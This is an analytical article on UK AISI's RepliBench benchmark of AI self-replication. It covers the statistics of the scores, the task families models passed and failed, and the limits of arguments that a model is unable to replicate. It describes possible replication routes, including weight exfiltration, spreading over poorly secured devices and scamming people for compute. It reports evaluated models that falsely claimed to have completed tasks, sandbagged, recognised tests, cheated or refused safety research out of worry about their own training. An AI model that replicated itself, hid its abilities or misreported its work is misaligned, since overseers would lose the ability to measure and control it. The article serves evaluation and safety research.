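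A result on a single hardest task also depends more on chance than an average over several tasks. If an agent has a 5% chance of success per attempt on the hardest task in each of ten families, and makes ten attempts at each, it will pass about four of those families through luck alone. Repeating the tests could easily give two or six.

An agent that fails ten times out of ten could also have a true success rate of up to about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level, which would give it a pass@10 of 95%. To rule out a success rate of 6.7% with the same confidence, a tester would need to see 44 failures in a row. In 2026, more than a year after RepliBench came out, UK AISI released optstop, a tool that addresses this kind of problem by continuing to run a test where the results are uncertain and stopping where they are precise or stable enough.

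### Where the 50% line comes from

Neither AISI's blog post nor its *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains why AISI chose 50% or combined it with ten attempts. AISI had already used pass@10, also ten attempts, in its 2024 cyber tests, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90% on tasks for technically minded beginners and 36% on tasks for people with one to three years' experience in cybersecurity. AISI published those scores without sorting them into passes and failures.

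AISI also uses a 50% success rate when it estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, following a method from METR. That figure is the chance of completing a task in a single attempt, whereas RepliBench measures the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A RepliBench pass therefore requires less skill than a 50% success rate on AISI's measure. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would score 99.9% on RepliBench.

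The threshold is lenient more because a model gets ten attempts than because the threshold is set at 50%. Raising it to 90% would still require a success rate of only about 21% per attempt, whereas keeping it at 50% and allowing a single attempt would require a success rate above 50%.

A lenient threshold is useful in a benchmark meant to give early warning, because an agent can pass before it can use a skill consistently, and developers can often make the agent more reliable with better scaffolds or further training. However, a pass doesn't distinguish a skill the agent has barely acquired from one it has mastered. Publishing the success rate per attempt alongside pass@10, as US AISI did for o1, would separate the two.

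The 50% threshold is a convention for reporting results. AISI does not describe it as the level at which a model becomes dangerous. It judged that the models of April 2025 posed no immediate threat of autonomous replication, even though the best of them was above the threshold in most families. In its two publications, AISI also does not tie any decision, such as whether a developer should release a model, to the number of families the model passes.

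## Which task families the models passed and failed

In April 2025, the best of the seven models AISI tested passed 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families, meaning that it had a pass@10 score above 50% on each. It passed the hardest variants of nine families. The text of AISI's blog post does not name the model, but it was almost certainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. That model has the highest score of the seven whose RepliBench results are listed on TakeoverBench's *Self-proliferation* page.

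### Families passed only in easier form

The two counts suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed nine families in their hardest variants, passed six more only in an easier form, and failed the other five. The blog post does not list the families behind either count, so this inference assumes that a model that passes a family's hardest variant also passes the family as a whole. That should nearly always be true, since the other variants are easier.

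If so, six of the 15 passes depended on easier variants, and the model fell short of the hardest level in 11 of 20 families. AISI wrote that "a few key tasks" were holding the models back. That description fits the five families the model failed outright better than the 11 it failed at the hardest level.

The model may have succeeded at some tasks in the five families it failed. For example, if a family has one easy task that the model always completes and two harder ones that it never completes, and AISI averages the three, the model scores 33% and fails the family.

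Only the family with the KYC check is easy to place among the five, because the models failed that check completely. Weight Exfiltration could be one of the five or one of the six, because the models had trouble mainly with the more realistic defences. The blog post charts the results for Recursive Replication but gives no score in the text.

Both counts are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone. Another model may have passed a family that it failed, but the post does not say how many families the other six models passed, or how many were passed by at least one model.

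### Obtaining resources

The models did best at tasks with well-defined interfaces, most of which involve getting money or compute. AISI found that they were good at navigating cloud providers' websites, choosing suitably sized servers and handling cryptocurrency transactions.

In these tasks, the agent has a limited number of options at each step and soon finds out whether it chose well. A web form has labelled fields and usually rejects mistakes immediately, and a cryptocurrency payment either succeeds or fails. Choosing a server requires some calculation, because a machine with too little memory cannot run the model and one with far too much wastes money, but the provider publishes the sizes and prices.

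Making money was harder, though the models had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. The post does not give the amounts or the success rate, or explain how AISI simulated the people, so it is difficult to guess how the models would have done with real people.

Because of the KYC failure, AISI concluded that the models would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system unless people helped them. The models could send cryptocurrency, so they might have paid for a server that way instead, but they would still have needed money in the wallet and a provider that accepted cryptocurrency.

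### The KYC forecast

The models failed the KYC check, but image generation improved after the tests, and AISI predicted that KYC scores would rise substantially as new models came out. AISI published two of the ID cards that models made during the test and noted that the cards were often too simple.

The forecast depends partly on tools outside the language model. An agent may rely on separate software for its images, so its know-your-customer (KYC) score could rise when that software improves, even if the model gets no better at planning or carrying out a task. The KYC failure was therefore weaker evidence of a lasting limit than a failure to plan a long series of steps would have been.

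No public result shows whether the forecast was right. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published eight months later, lists KYC checks among the tasks used to track self-replication but gives no separate score for them.

In the third quarter of 2025, the best model scored 84% in the domain that AISI labelled "obtain compute", an indirect clue that it may have sometimes passed the KYC check. If the domain had six equally weighted evaluations, including the KYC check, a model that always failed the check could score at most 83%. With equal weighting, the domain would need at least seven evaluations for such a model to reach 84%.

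AISI's progress chart used only 11 evaluations across all four domains. If the domain scores came from the same 11 and seven of those were in one domain, only four evaluations would remain for the other three domains. So it seems more likely that AISI left the KYC check out of the "obtain compute" score, or that a model had begun to pass the check at least some of the time. This reasoning doesn't hold if AISI used all 20 families for the domain scores or weighted some tasks more than others, and it may have done either.

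### Obtaining weights

In April 2025 the models struggled to get past the more realistic defences around model weights. AISI's wording implies that they did better against simpler protection, but it does not give a success rate for any level, so a developer cannot use the published results to work out how much security would have stopped these models.

By the third quarter, AISI reported a top score of 80% in this domain. This is an average success rate, so a model could reach it while failing every attempt at strongly protected tasks. For example, a model that always completed four of five tasks but never the best-protected one would score 80%.

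### Replicating onto compute and persistence

The models were weakest at installing working copies of themselves on other machines and at keeping access to those machines. AISI reported that even the five best models struggled in both domains, particularly with setting up "robust and persistent agent deployments from scratch".

One possible reason is that these tasks offer much less guidance than a sign-up page, where the agent can see what to enter next. An early mistake may also cause no visible problem until much later, when the agent has to work out which of its many actions caused it.

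In Recursive Replication, an agent could also start a copy that runs normally but lacks a file it needs to make the next copy. The agent would appear to have succeeded until that copy tried to replicate itself.

The difference between these domains and obtaining resources also affects which failures are likely to last. Better image software might be enough to raise a KYC score. Deploying a robust copy requires an agent to carry out a long series of technical steps without losing track, and models were improving quickly at that kind of work in 2025.

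### Scores for the seven models

TakeoverBench gives overall scores for individual models, citing the RepliBench paper as its source, but does not explain what the percentages measure. These scores are a third party's reading of AISI's results. The text of AISI's blog post gives no such scores.

| Model | Release date given by TakeoverBench | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 13% |
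| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 28% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 60% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 52% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 68% |

The list broadly fits the "clear upward trend" that AISI described, but newer models did not always do better. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini both scored lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out several months earlier. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet later in 2024, and TakeoverBench does not specify which version scored 60%.

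A chart of the best score so far would leave out the two lower results. Its line would stay at 60% from June 2024 until Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised it to 68%. AISI used lines of this kind in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. They are useful for following the most capable model at any time, but they don't show how a typical new model performed.

The percentages could be average pass@10 scores or average success rates per attempt. They are not the share of the 20 families each model passed, which would always be a multiple of 5% and would be 75% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rather than 68%.

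The 68% average seems more likely to be a pass@10 score than a success rate per attempt, at least if every family counts equally. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored zero on the KYC check and could have averaged at most 50% in each of the other four families it failed. For its success rate per attempt to be 68%, it would have had to average at least 77% across the 15 families it passed. That is possible, but the model failed the hardest variants in six of those families. A pass@10 average of 68% would require much less consistent performance.

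### Results from later in 2025

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* extends the results by tracking progress since 2023 on 11 of the 20 evaluations and giving new scores for each domain.

The best model from early 2023 had an average success rate below 5% on the 11 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%. AISI says both were closed models, but gives no figures in the text for open-weight ones. It does not name any of the models, so it is unclear whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the two.

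The uncertainty in these averages is fairly large, because 11 evaluations are a small sample. AISI calculates the standard error, a measure of that uncertainty, from how much a model's success rate varies between tasks. Treating the 11 evaluations as 11 tasks, a model with an average of about 60% would have the largest standard error if it always succeeded at some and always failed at the rest:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 11) ≈ 0.15

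That is 15 percentage points. The rise from under 5% to over 60% is much larger, so there is little doubt that the models improved at these tasks. A difference of a few points between two models would mean very little.

Models improved similarly at software engineering. AISI reported that success rates on tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. Much of the gain on RepliBench may therefore have come from models getting better at long computer tasks in general, rather than at skills specific to replication. If so, RepliBench scores will probably keep rising as long as general ability does, even if no developer trains a model to replicate.

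The domain scores are from the third quarter of 2025, when AISI compared the five best models.

| Domain | How models did in April 2025 | Top score, third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources ("obtain compute" in the later report) | Good with cloud providers and cryptocurrency, some success at persuasion, complete failure at the KYC check | 84% |
| Obtaining weights | Struggled with more realistic defences | 80% |
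| Persistence | Struggled | 70% |
| Replicating onto compute | Struggled | 46% |

The models' strengths and weaknesses were broadly the same as in April. AISI said they were best at the early stages of replication, getting compute and money, and weaker at the later ones. It still described them as struggling with persistence, although the top score there was 70%. AISI reports only the best model's score in each domain, so the other four may have been well behind.

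The same model may not have led in every domain. For example, the model that came first at renting servers might have been mediocre at installing copies on them. The top scores in the four domains average 70%, so no single model could have averaged more than 70% across them if each domain counted equally.

Getting access to a server was part of the models' strongest domain, and they were weakest at the next step, installing a working copy on it. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* could therefore mislead readers by saying that models struggled with tasks such as accessing a new computing resource.

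Even the lowest of the four scores, 46%, might have counted as a pass in April. Depending on how the successes were spread across the tasks, that score could correspond to a pass@10 anywhere from 46%, just below the threshold, to 99.8%.

### GPT-4 at 28% and a model under 5%

The two sets of scores seem to conflict. TakeoverBench gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of 28%, while AISI reported that the best model from early 2023 scored under 5%. AISI does not name the model, but GPT-4 is the obvious candidate. If it was a different model, GPT-4 scored even lower on the 11 evaluations.

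Both figures could nevertheless be right, because the measures may be different. Suppose GPT-4 succeeded in 3.2% of its attempts at every task. Its average success rate would be 3.2%, which is under 5%, and its pass@10 would be:

1 − (1 − 0.032)¹⁰ ≈ 28%

So if TakeoverBench's percentages are pass@10 scores, the two results could describe exactly the same performance.

The choice of tasks could also explain the gap. AISI's figure covers 11 evaluations, while TakeoverBench describes the benchmark as having 20 families. If both used the average success rate and GPT-4 averaged 5% on the 11, it would have needed about 56% on the other nine to average 28% overall. That would be plausible if AISI had left out the easiest families, but AISI has not explained how it chose the 11.

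The two sources may not have used the same version of the model. AISI dates each model by its first release, but for some models released before 2025 it tested a later version. It notes that this could make progress look slower than it was, because a model with an early date may have benefited from later improvements.

Mixing AISI's scores with TakeoverBench's gives misleading results. AISI's scores rise at least twelvefold, from under 5% to over 60%, but performance would seem to have only about doubled if the starting point were TakeoverBench's 28%. Progress might even seem to have stopped if TakeoverBench's 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were compared with AISI's "over 60%" for models a few months later. A comparison over time needs the same tasks and the same measure, and of the published results, only AISI's scores on the 11 evaluations clearly meet both conditions.

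### No published scores for 2026 models

AISI has published no RepliBench scores for models released in 2026. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025, and TakeoverBench's list ends with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AISI's blog posts on newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, are about cyber abilities and unsanctioned behaviour. As of late October 2026, AISI had announced no new RepliBench results on its blog.

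AISI may have newer, unpublished scores. In December 2025, it wrote that it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, so the lack of published scores is not evidence that AISI has stopped running the tests or that newer models did badly on them.

The published scores are too old to describe the best current models. According to TakeoverBench, the top score rose by 55 percentage points in the 27 months between GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At that pace, it would have reached 100% around the middle of 2026. Progress may have been slower, since the remaining tasks are probably the hardest, but the top score could have changed a lot since the last published result.

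Other tests suggest that models have improved a lot since 2025. In one test from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Claude Opus 4 produced a working copy of an AI model in 6% of runs and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 in 81%, excluding refusals. Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) lists GLM-5.2 among the models that completed the whole process in Anthropic's simplified tests. Neither result can be converted into a RepliBench score, because the tasks are different, but both make it unsafe to assume that models still have the weaknesses they had in 2025.

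If AISI publishes new scores, readers will need to check how much computing power the agents could use as well as which tasks they attempted. In 2026, AISI reported that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured ability and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. A model tested under a higher limit than Claude 3.7 Sonnet was could score better partly because of the extra computing power.

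## When a failed run does not show inability

An agent can fail a RepliBench task because it lacks the skill or because it never properly tried. AISI saw both, and warned that some of what it saw "could potentially confound capability evaluations". Its blog post describes five kinds of failure, but not how often each occurred or in which models.

### Five kinds of failure

To tell the five apart, an evaluator has to read the transcript, the log of a run. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains that a transcript usually contains the task instruction, the agent's comments, its tool calls and their outputs. The calls and outputs are the best evidence because they record what the agent did, not just what it wrote about it.

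Some models claimed to have completed a task when they had taken no action. The transcript of such a run contains a claim of success but no tool calls that could have achieved it. The run is not evidence that the model lacks the skill, because the model never attempted the task. A model that makes sensible calls, gets error messages and then reports success has also misreported the result, but its failed attempt is evidence against its ability.

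Other models noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to finish. An evaluator would look for a remark about the simulation followed by a refusal. The refusal is not evidence that the agent could not do the remaining steps, and the work before it may show that the agent could do the earlier ones. The same agent might have continued on a real provider's website if nothing there suggested a simulation.

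Models also skipped key subtasks that seemed ethically dubious. When a model skips a subtask, the transcript doesn't show whether it could have done it. The model might have skipped it because it lacked the ability. A stated objection, or success at a harmless task that needs the same skill, makes the ethical explanation more likely.

Incomplete work is usually better evidence of inability. If an agent tried a step several times, got errors and submitted its work without that step, it probably couldn't complete the step under those conditions. The evaluator should still check whether the run hit a limit on time or tokens (the units of text a model processes), because the limit may have stopped an agent that was making progress.

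The hardest failures to classify are those where the agent, against instructions, stops making tool calls with much of its allowance left. Giving up is a real weakness in an agent that would have to keep itself running for months without help. But it is weaker evidence that the agent lacks the skill being tested, because a scaffold can prompt the agent to continue.

### How often agents don't try

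UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers a different set of tests, in which nine models each attempted 71 hacking puzzles ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. One model, labelled B4, did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts.

In these transcripts, 95% of B4's messages were apologies that it couldn't comply, although the transcripts' length of about 800 messages made it look as if B4 had worked hard. B4 typically submitted these apologies as answers, and the scaffold kept returning a message that the answer was wrong. UK AISI concluded that it could not comment on B4's ability to solve the puzzles that the model had not attempted.

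For another model, 31% of transcripts contained a warning that the task might break the developer's usage policy. Three other models tended to give up, writing longer messages and making fewer tool calls as a run went on. One of them explained at length that it did not have the files it needed. An evaluator would have to check whether that was true, since a bug in the test can also make a task impossible.

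The rates don't apply to RepliBench, which has different tasks. UK AISI also did not establish which of the failures different prompts would have prevented.

Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts closely, so evaluators use other models to scan them. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a process for repeatedly testing and refining a scanner, which CAISI worked out with UK AISI and other evaluators.

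### Ten failures, four of them refusals

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task, refusing in four and trying but failing in six. Its score is 0 of 10 if refusals count as failures, or 0 of 6 if the tester excludes them. Both are 0%, but the second rests on less evidence. At 95% confidence, six failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 39%, compared with 26% for ten. Six attempts are also too few to estimate pass@10, so the tester would need at least four more attempts in which the agent tries the task.

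The two methods give different scores once some attempts succeed.

| Ten attempts | Refusals counted as failures | Refusals set aside | If every refused attempt would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 refusals, 6 failures | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 4 refusals, 3 failures, 3 successes | 30% | 50% | 70% |

A success rate that counts refusals as failures measures how often the agent, as it stands, completes the task when told to. Excluding refusals gives the rate at which it succeeds when it tries. This is closer to what RepliBench is meant to measure, because the agent may not always refuse. AISI notes, for example, that people can cheaply remove the refusals of open-weight models.

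A tester who excludes refusals assumes that the refused attempts would have gone like the others, which may be wrong. If an agent refuses only after exploring enough to notice the simulation, the tester may be discarding the agent's most competent runs. The last column of the table gives the upper limit.

Refusals can also change whether a model passes. An agent that succeeds in 10% of genuine attempts has a pass@10 of about 65%. If it refuses 40% of the time and refusals count as failures, its success rate falls to 6% and its pass@10 to about 46%, just below the 50% threshold. AISI does not say in its blog post how it counted refusals in RepliBench.

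Willingness also changes from one model to the next. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, sometimes because they were worried about being involved in their own training. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported almost no refusals from the newer Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. A similar change on RepliBench would raise scores even if the newer models were no more skilled. In the second row of the table, the score would rise from 30% to 50%.

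### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is harder to notice than a refusal because the model deliberately performs worse than it can while appearing to try. A model could hide a dangerous skill this way. AISI confirmed in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models can sandbag subtly when told to, even open-weight models several generations behind the leading ones.

To check whether any models deliberately underperformed without being prompted to, AISI ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests. The monitor found no model reasoning "out loud" about an intention to underperform. In a few cases, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. AISI does not say how many such cases there were, what the models did differently, or whether any of the transcripts came from RepliBench.

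If the monitor would have caught every stated intention, finding none in 2,700 runs suggests that they occur in fewer than about one in 900 runs, again with 95% confidence. But this limit covers only what models write down. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that models which broke the rules of a test often did not mention it in their written reasoning, and a model could presumably underperform without mentioning it either.

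Monitors also confuse sandbagging with honest mistakes, which are more common on harder tasks. AISI's detection methods were less accurate when it tried them on a larger model doing a complex task with tools, which is the kind of task RepliBench uses.

UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* later tested transcript review on models known to underperform. One team trained five models, some to underperform in tests and some as decoys, and a second team tried to tell them apart. Transcript review failed, whether by people or software, because the first team had trained the underperforming models to imitate weaker ones very closely.

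Further training worked better, and every sandbagging model recovered its full performance after training on a single example from the test in question. But models that had not been sandbagging improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. Outside testers also often lack the access to train a model, and it is hard to write perfect solutions to open-ended tasks to use as training examples. UK AISI adds that real sandbagging might be easier to spot than its artificial version, because a model would probably have to reason about when to sandbag.

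On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gets about a quarter of the answers right, so a much lower score suggests that the test-taker knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this idea from forensic neuropsychology on small language models told to underperform, but the models tended to favour certain answer positions instead. The method would not help with RepliBench anyway, because an agent that guesses how to deploy a copy of itself will almost always score zero, and so will one that fails on purpose.

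### Models that recognise a test

Recent models are good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at separating tests from real conversations, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each closed developer did better than its predecessors. UK AISI found that all four Claude models in its sabotage study could reliably distinguish the study's scenarios from real use when asked.

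An agent can also learn about a test by inspecting its environment. In April 2026, UK AISI put an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox and tried to hide where the agent was running. The agent still identified AISI and one of the human operators.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted or act on it, and Li and colleagues measured neither. The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would, and another in which recognising a test and acting on it were separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model remarked on being tested too often for the results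 to be reliable.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) may explain part of the disagreement. It found that test awareness and refusal partly share internal mechanisms in one open-weight model. Suppressing the activity associated with remarks about being tested also made the model refuse less, even in runs where it would not have made such a remark. The remarks themselves accounted for only 4–10% of the drop in refusals.

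If RepliBench agents work similarly, an evaluator can't remove the runs where a model mentions the simulation and assume the rest are unaffected. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that such remarks were extremely rare in its tests, and described it as likely that models were sometimes aware of the simulation without saying so.

A model that recognises a test will not necessarily score lower. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it sees that its actions have no consequences. Such a model might complete a RepliBench task that it would refuse on the live internet. Its score would still fairly measure its skill, but would be a poor guide to how it would behave. Their method works with any test built in Inspect, so AISI could use it to find out how easily models recognise RepliBench.

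### Better scaffolds and larger budgets

An agent may perform below the underlying model's ability even when it tries its best. Evaluators call this under-elicitation, and a basic scaffold is a common cause.

AISI measured the effect of scaffolding on SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering tasks, by comparing the strongest model in a simple scaffold with the strongest model in the best scaffold built by outside developers. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. AISI does not make clear whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. Historically, even the newest model in a simple scaffold had not matched the best agent of the previous generation.

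By December 2025 the gap seemed to be narrowing. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds mattered less or whether, for example, the benchmark had become too easy to show a difference. The 40% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what a new scaffold would add today, and it never applied to RepliBench.

In AISI's cyber tests, two weeks of concentrated work on an agent's scaffold (its instructions, tools and structure) raised its success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold needed about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate. AISI's blog post does not describe the scaffold used for RepliBench or how much effort went into improving it.

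The token budget also matters. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. No model completed the 20-hour simulated network attack mentioned earlier with fewer than 30 million tokens. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, however, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. UK AISI's explanation is that extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work.

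Agents can check their work in many RepliBench tasks, for instance by seeing whether a new copy responds, but this uses tokens. Longer tasks also need more tokens, so a tight token limit would most affect tasks such as deploying copies across several machines, where the models scored lowest. Without knowing the limit, readers can't tell how much it lowered those scores.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting scores across a range of compute budgets. If a score is still rising at the largest budget, the model could probably do better with more compute.

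### How far the scores are lower bounds

A genuine success shows that an agent can do a task in the sandbox, but a failure has several possible explanations, so RepliBench scores are best treated as lower bounds on what the models could have done at the same tasks. AISI accepts that its results may underestimate models in general, because it often cannot fine-tune them, does not give them as much computing power as they could use, and does not always build special scaffolds.

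This holds only if the successes are genuine. In its cyber tests, UK AISI found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for a solution. Unnoticed cheating would make a model look more skilled than it is. UK AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability tests and knows of no successful cheating in its reported results. It wrote this more than a year after publishing RepliBench, and does not describe how it reviewed the RepliBench runs. Luck can also raise a score, especially when a single success in ten attempts is enough. The same agent could also do worse on the live internet than in the sandbox, so a sandbox result does not set a lower bound for the live internet.

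AISI does not estimate how far its scores understate the models' abilities, and the gap probably differs between task families. The complete failure at the KYC check is fairly strong evidence of inability with the tools available in early 2025, because the ID cards AISI published show that models were trying to pass. Failures at deploying copies and keeping access to machines are less conclusive, because those tasks are long and a refusal, an early stop or a small budget could have ended a run before the agent reached the limit of its skill. Anyone making an inability argument (that a system is safe because it lacks a capability the harm requires) would first need to rule out those explanations.

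## What component scores say about replication as a whole

RepliBench gives stronger evidence that a model can't replicate than that it can. A model that lacks one essential skill will fail at that step, however good it is at everything else, but a model may have every skill and still fail to combine them.

### The inability argument

AISI presents RepliBench results as evidence for safety cases based on inability. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For replication, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

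1. A model needs every skill on RepliBench's list to replicate.
2. This model lacks at least one of them.
3. So this model probably cannot replicate.

If both premises are true, the model can't replicate. The conclusion is only probable because either premise could be wrong. If an assessor is 80% confident in the first premise and 90% confident in the second, and the two are independent, the assessor should be at least 72% confident that the model can't replicate. The right figure may be higher, because the model could be unable to replicate for another reason even if a premise is false.

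The argument is stronger when a model lacks several skills. The best model in April 2025 failed five of the 20 task families, so it could replicate only if all five failures were misleading. If each failure independently had a 30% chance of being misleading, the chance that all five were would be about 0.2%.

A model's failures on different task families are unlikely to be independent, since one better scaffold might turn several of them into passes. The argument that these failures would prevent replication also gets weaker as models improve. Once a model fails only one family, the argument depends on whether that failure is genuine and whether replication requires that skill.

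### Routes the tree may omit

The first premise is false if an agent can replicate without using all the listed skills. As noted earlier, an open-weight model doesn't have to steal its weights, and an agent that relies on a hosted model can copy just its scaffold.

According to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, Anthropic's researchers also thought a replicator might spread slowly across poorly secured devices as a "digital slime mold", break into data centres rapidly, or scam people for compute credits. Each route would need a different mix of skills. An agent living on household devices, for example, would need neither a bank account nor a cloud provider, so failing a KYC check would not be evidence that it couldn't spread.

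A replicator might also need less powerful hardware than an analyst would expect. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model with 26 billion parameters ran across 15 cheap Android TV boxes. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, so an agent would take about 21 minutes to write a 500-token step, or a few paragraphs. That would be too slow for a customer waiting for an answer, but a replicator might have no deadline.

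New routes to replication can appear after the analysts have finished their tree. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions a project that claimed to let agents run on a decentralised network of machines. Its author suspected a cryptocurrency scam, but thought it plausible that someone would launch a working version within about a year. An agent on such a network might not need an account with an ordinary cloud provider.

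Some failures are still evidence against nearly every route to replication. Any agent that copies its weights has to get a model running on another machine and keep it running, whether it rented the machine, broke into it or was given it. Failures in those two domains are therefore better support for an argument that an agent can't replicate than failure at a KYC check, which matters only to an agent that needs the traditional financial system.

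### Help from a person

A person could make up for a skill that the agent lacks, for example by paying for its server. The replication would then not be autonomous, but the copies could do just as much harm. An argument that an agent cannot replicate should either be limited to unaided replication or account for the help people might provide.

How often the agent needs human help matters. A person has to leak a model's weights only once for every later copy to benefit. But if someone has to pay for each new server, the copies can multiply only as fast as that person's money allows, and the growth ends when the person stops paying.

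Models tested in RepliBench had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, so a model's skill at persuasion could make up for a gap elsewhere. For example, a model that can't earn money may be able to get it from someone who may not know what it is for. This weakens any argument that treats the task families as separate barriers to replication.

### Failing a family without lacking the skill

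The second premise is that the model lacks a skill, and the evidence for it is a failed task family. A refusal or a poor scaffold could explain the failure, as the previous section described. Even an agent that tries its best with good tools and falls below the 50% pass threshold may still be able to do the task.

A model with a pass@10 score of 45% fails the family, yet it succeeds about once in every 17 attempts. That is unreliable, but an agent that can keep trying will succeed fairly soon. Scores therefore support a claim that a model is unable to do the tasks only if they are close to zero. In April 2025, models met that standard by failing the KYC check completely. AISI's blog post does not report how many of the other failed families also had scores near zero.

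The conclusion also applies only to the model, scaffold and tools that AISI tested, so a developer who changes any of them has to make the argument again.

### Why passing every part is not enough

AISI wrote that it was "not claiming that success on all component tasks guarantees end-to-end replication capability". The listed skills may all be necessary but not sufficient for replication.

One reason is that testers prepare each task, telling the agent what to do and giving it a suitable place to start. An agent replicating on its own would have to work out the next step and start from whatever the previous step had left behind. For example, it might rent a server with only just enough memory for the weights, and the copy would then crash when it started work. In separate tests, the agent would pass the rental task and begin the next one on a server of the right size.

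A long chain also gives a model more to keep track of. A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), in their paper on the self-replication benchmark *SOCK*, warn that this limit can cause failures of reasoning, and they expect the problem to be worse when copies make further copies. An agent that has spent hours installing software may no longer have its original plan in its context.

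Completing the whole replication chain unnoticed is harder than completing any one part of it. A cloud provider might overlook an odd sign-up, but look again when the new account starts moving hundreds of gigabytes. Nobody can connect the two events when they are tested separately in different sandboxes.

The tree may also omit a requirement. For example, a replicator needs a steady income to pay for real servers every month, but a test with simulated services might check only that the agent can make one payment. An agent could therefore pass every test and still go offline after a month.

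### The arithmetic of four stages

Treating RepliBench's four domains as successive stages gives a rough idea of how much harder it is to complete all four than to complete one. If an agent has the same probability *p* of succeeding at each stage, and the stages are independent, its chance of completing all four is *p*⁴.

| Success rate per attempt at each stage | One try at the whole chain | Ten tries at the whole chain | Ten tries at each stage |
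|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 0.002% | 0.02% | 6% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 18% |
| 30% | 0.8% | 8% | 89% |
| 60% | 13% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 66% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An agent that succeeds 60% of the time at each stage completes the chain only 13% of the time. Even an agent that succeeds 90% of the time at each stage would fail to complete it about a third of the time.

The first row describes an agent that only just meets the 50% line at every stage. With one try at each stage, it completes the chain about once in 50,000 attempts. If it can try each stage ten times and keep its progress, it has a 50% chance at each stage. Its chance of completing the chain is then 0.5⁴, or about 6%, which is about 3,000 times higher for the same agent.

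The column for ten tries at the whole chain applies to an agent that has to start again after every failure, perhaps because the provider closes its account. With a 6.7% chance of passing each stage, its chance of completing the chain in ten tries is still only about one in 5,000.

Even a success rate of one in 50,000 would produce about 20 successes in a million serious attempts, and companies run popular models an enormous number of times. The risk from a barely capable model therefore depends on how many attempts people or agents make, which RepliBench doesn't measure.

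For the number of copies to grow, each copy must also make more than one working successor, on average, before it goes offline. If each attempt has a 13% chance of success, a copy needs at least eight attempts in its lifetime, compared with two if the chance is 66%.

Applying the same multiplication to AISI's top domain scores from the third quarter of 2025 (84%, 80%, 70% and 46%) gives about 22%, or 27% for an open-weight model that can skip the weights domain. Neither figure is a realistic estimate of any model's chance of replicating, because the four scores may come from different models and each is an average over tasks of varying difficulty. If real replication required the hardest persistence task, a model that always failed it would have no chance of replicating, whatever its average score.

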